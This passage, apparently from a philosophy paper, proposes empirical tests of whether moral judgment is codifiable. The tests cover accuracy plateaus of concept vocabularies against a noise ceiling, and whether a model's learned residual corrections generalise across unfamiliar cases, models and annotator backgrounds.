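One test is whether completeness levels off as people add concepts to the vocabulary. Several teams would independently build vocabularies without evaluative words. In each round, the teams would fix their concepts and their rule before critics wrote new cases. People would supply the concept values, and at least five others would judge each case so that the researchers could estimate the noise ceiling.

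If a short rule reached the ceiling and stayed there over repeated rounds, that would be strong evidence that moral judgment in that domain is codifiable in all three senses. If only a rule with thousands of concepts did so, the judgment would be computable, and perhaps an outsider could apply the rule, but nobody would have found a standard that a person can survey.

Accuracy might also keep rising towards the ceiling without reaching it. Suppose a vocabulary of 20 concepts falls five points short, and each doubling halves the gap. With 1,280 concepts, the gap would be less than a tenth of a point, but no finite list would close it. That would fit Holton's principled particularism.

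The thesis would gain the most support if every team's accuracy levelled off below the ceiling at about the same point. One team might plateau because it lacked imagination. That explanation would be less plausible if teams from different traditions all plateaued there, though they might all have missed the same concept.

Researchers would train a residual on some kinds of case, such as friendship and money, and test it on unfamiliar kinds, such as humour and grief. The target should be people's considered judgments, which they give after learning the relevant facts and hearing objections, because first reactions can be misleading. Guarini notes that some people who condemn abortion after rape change their minds when they notice its similarity to the violinist case. A residual might therefore predict what people think after reflection better than it predicts their first reactions.

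If the residual stopped helping on unfamiliar cases, its benefit probably came from noise, wording or habits specific to the training topics. If it still helped on those cases, and also when other people retold the stories, the residual would contain something general. This could be a skill of the kind McDowell described, or a concept that nobody has named yet.

The test does not need a huge number of cases. If the residual corrects the code's verdict on 5% of the new cases and makes a correct verdict wrong on 2%, the net gain is three percentage points. A study with about 600 cases would have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

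**Comparing models and annotators.** One could also check whether different residuals make the same corrections. Their internal units have no shared meaning, so one should compare the verdicts they change. Suppose a code misjudges 100 acts and each of two residuals corrects 50 of them. If each set of corrections were random, about 25 would overlap. An overlap of 45 would suggest that the residuals respond to the same thing, or at least that the same cases are easy to correct.

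If the corrections changed whenever the engineers retrained the model, they would be poor candidates for moral knowledge. Stability across models is only modest evidence of such knowledge, because models often learn from similar text. Machidon and colleagues found that the three leading models overlapped more in the principles they selected than the annotators did (0.69 compared with 0.42). A shared residual might reflect the models' common training more than anything about morality.

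Stability across annotators from different backgrounds would be more persuasive. Machidon and colleagues' annotators shared a broadly Central European background. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), 77% of the annotators for one of Delphi's sources were white and 89% had some college education. A correction that appeared only with annotators from one community might express that community's customs. McDowell's view allows for this, but outsiders would want a reason to trust the correction.

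The strongest support for the uncodifiability thesis would be a shared plateau below the noise ceiling, plus a residual that improves considered judgments on unfamiliar cases and makes the same corrections for annotators from different backgrounds. That would be good evidence that competent people respond to something their best codes leave out. It would count against surveyable codes and codes an outsider could apply, but not against computability, because the residual is itself a program that makes the corrections. Critics could still respond by stating the missing standard and showing that it works on new cases.
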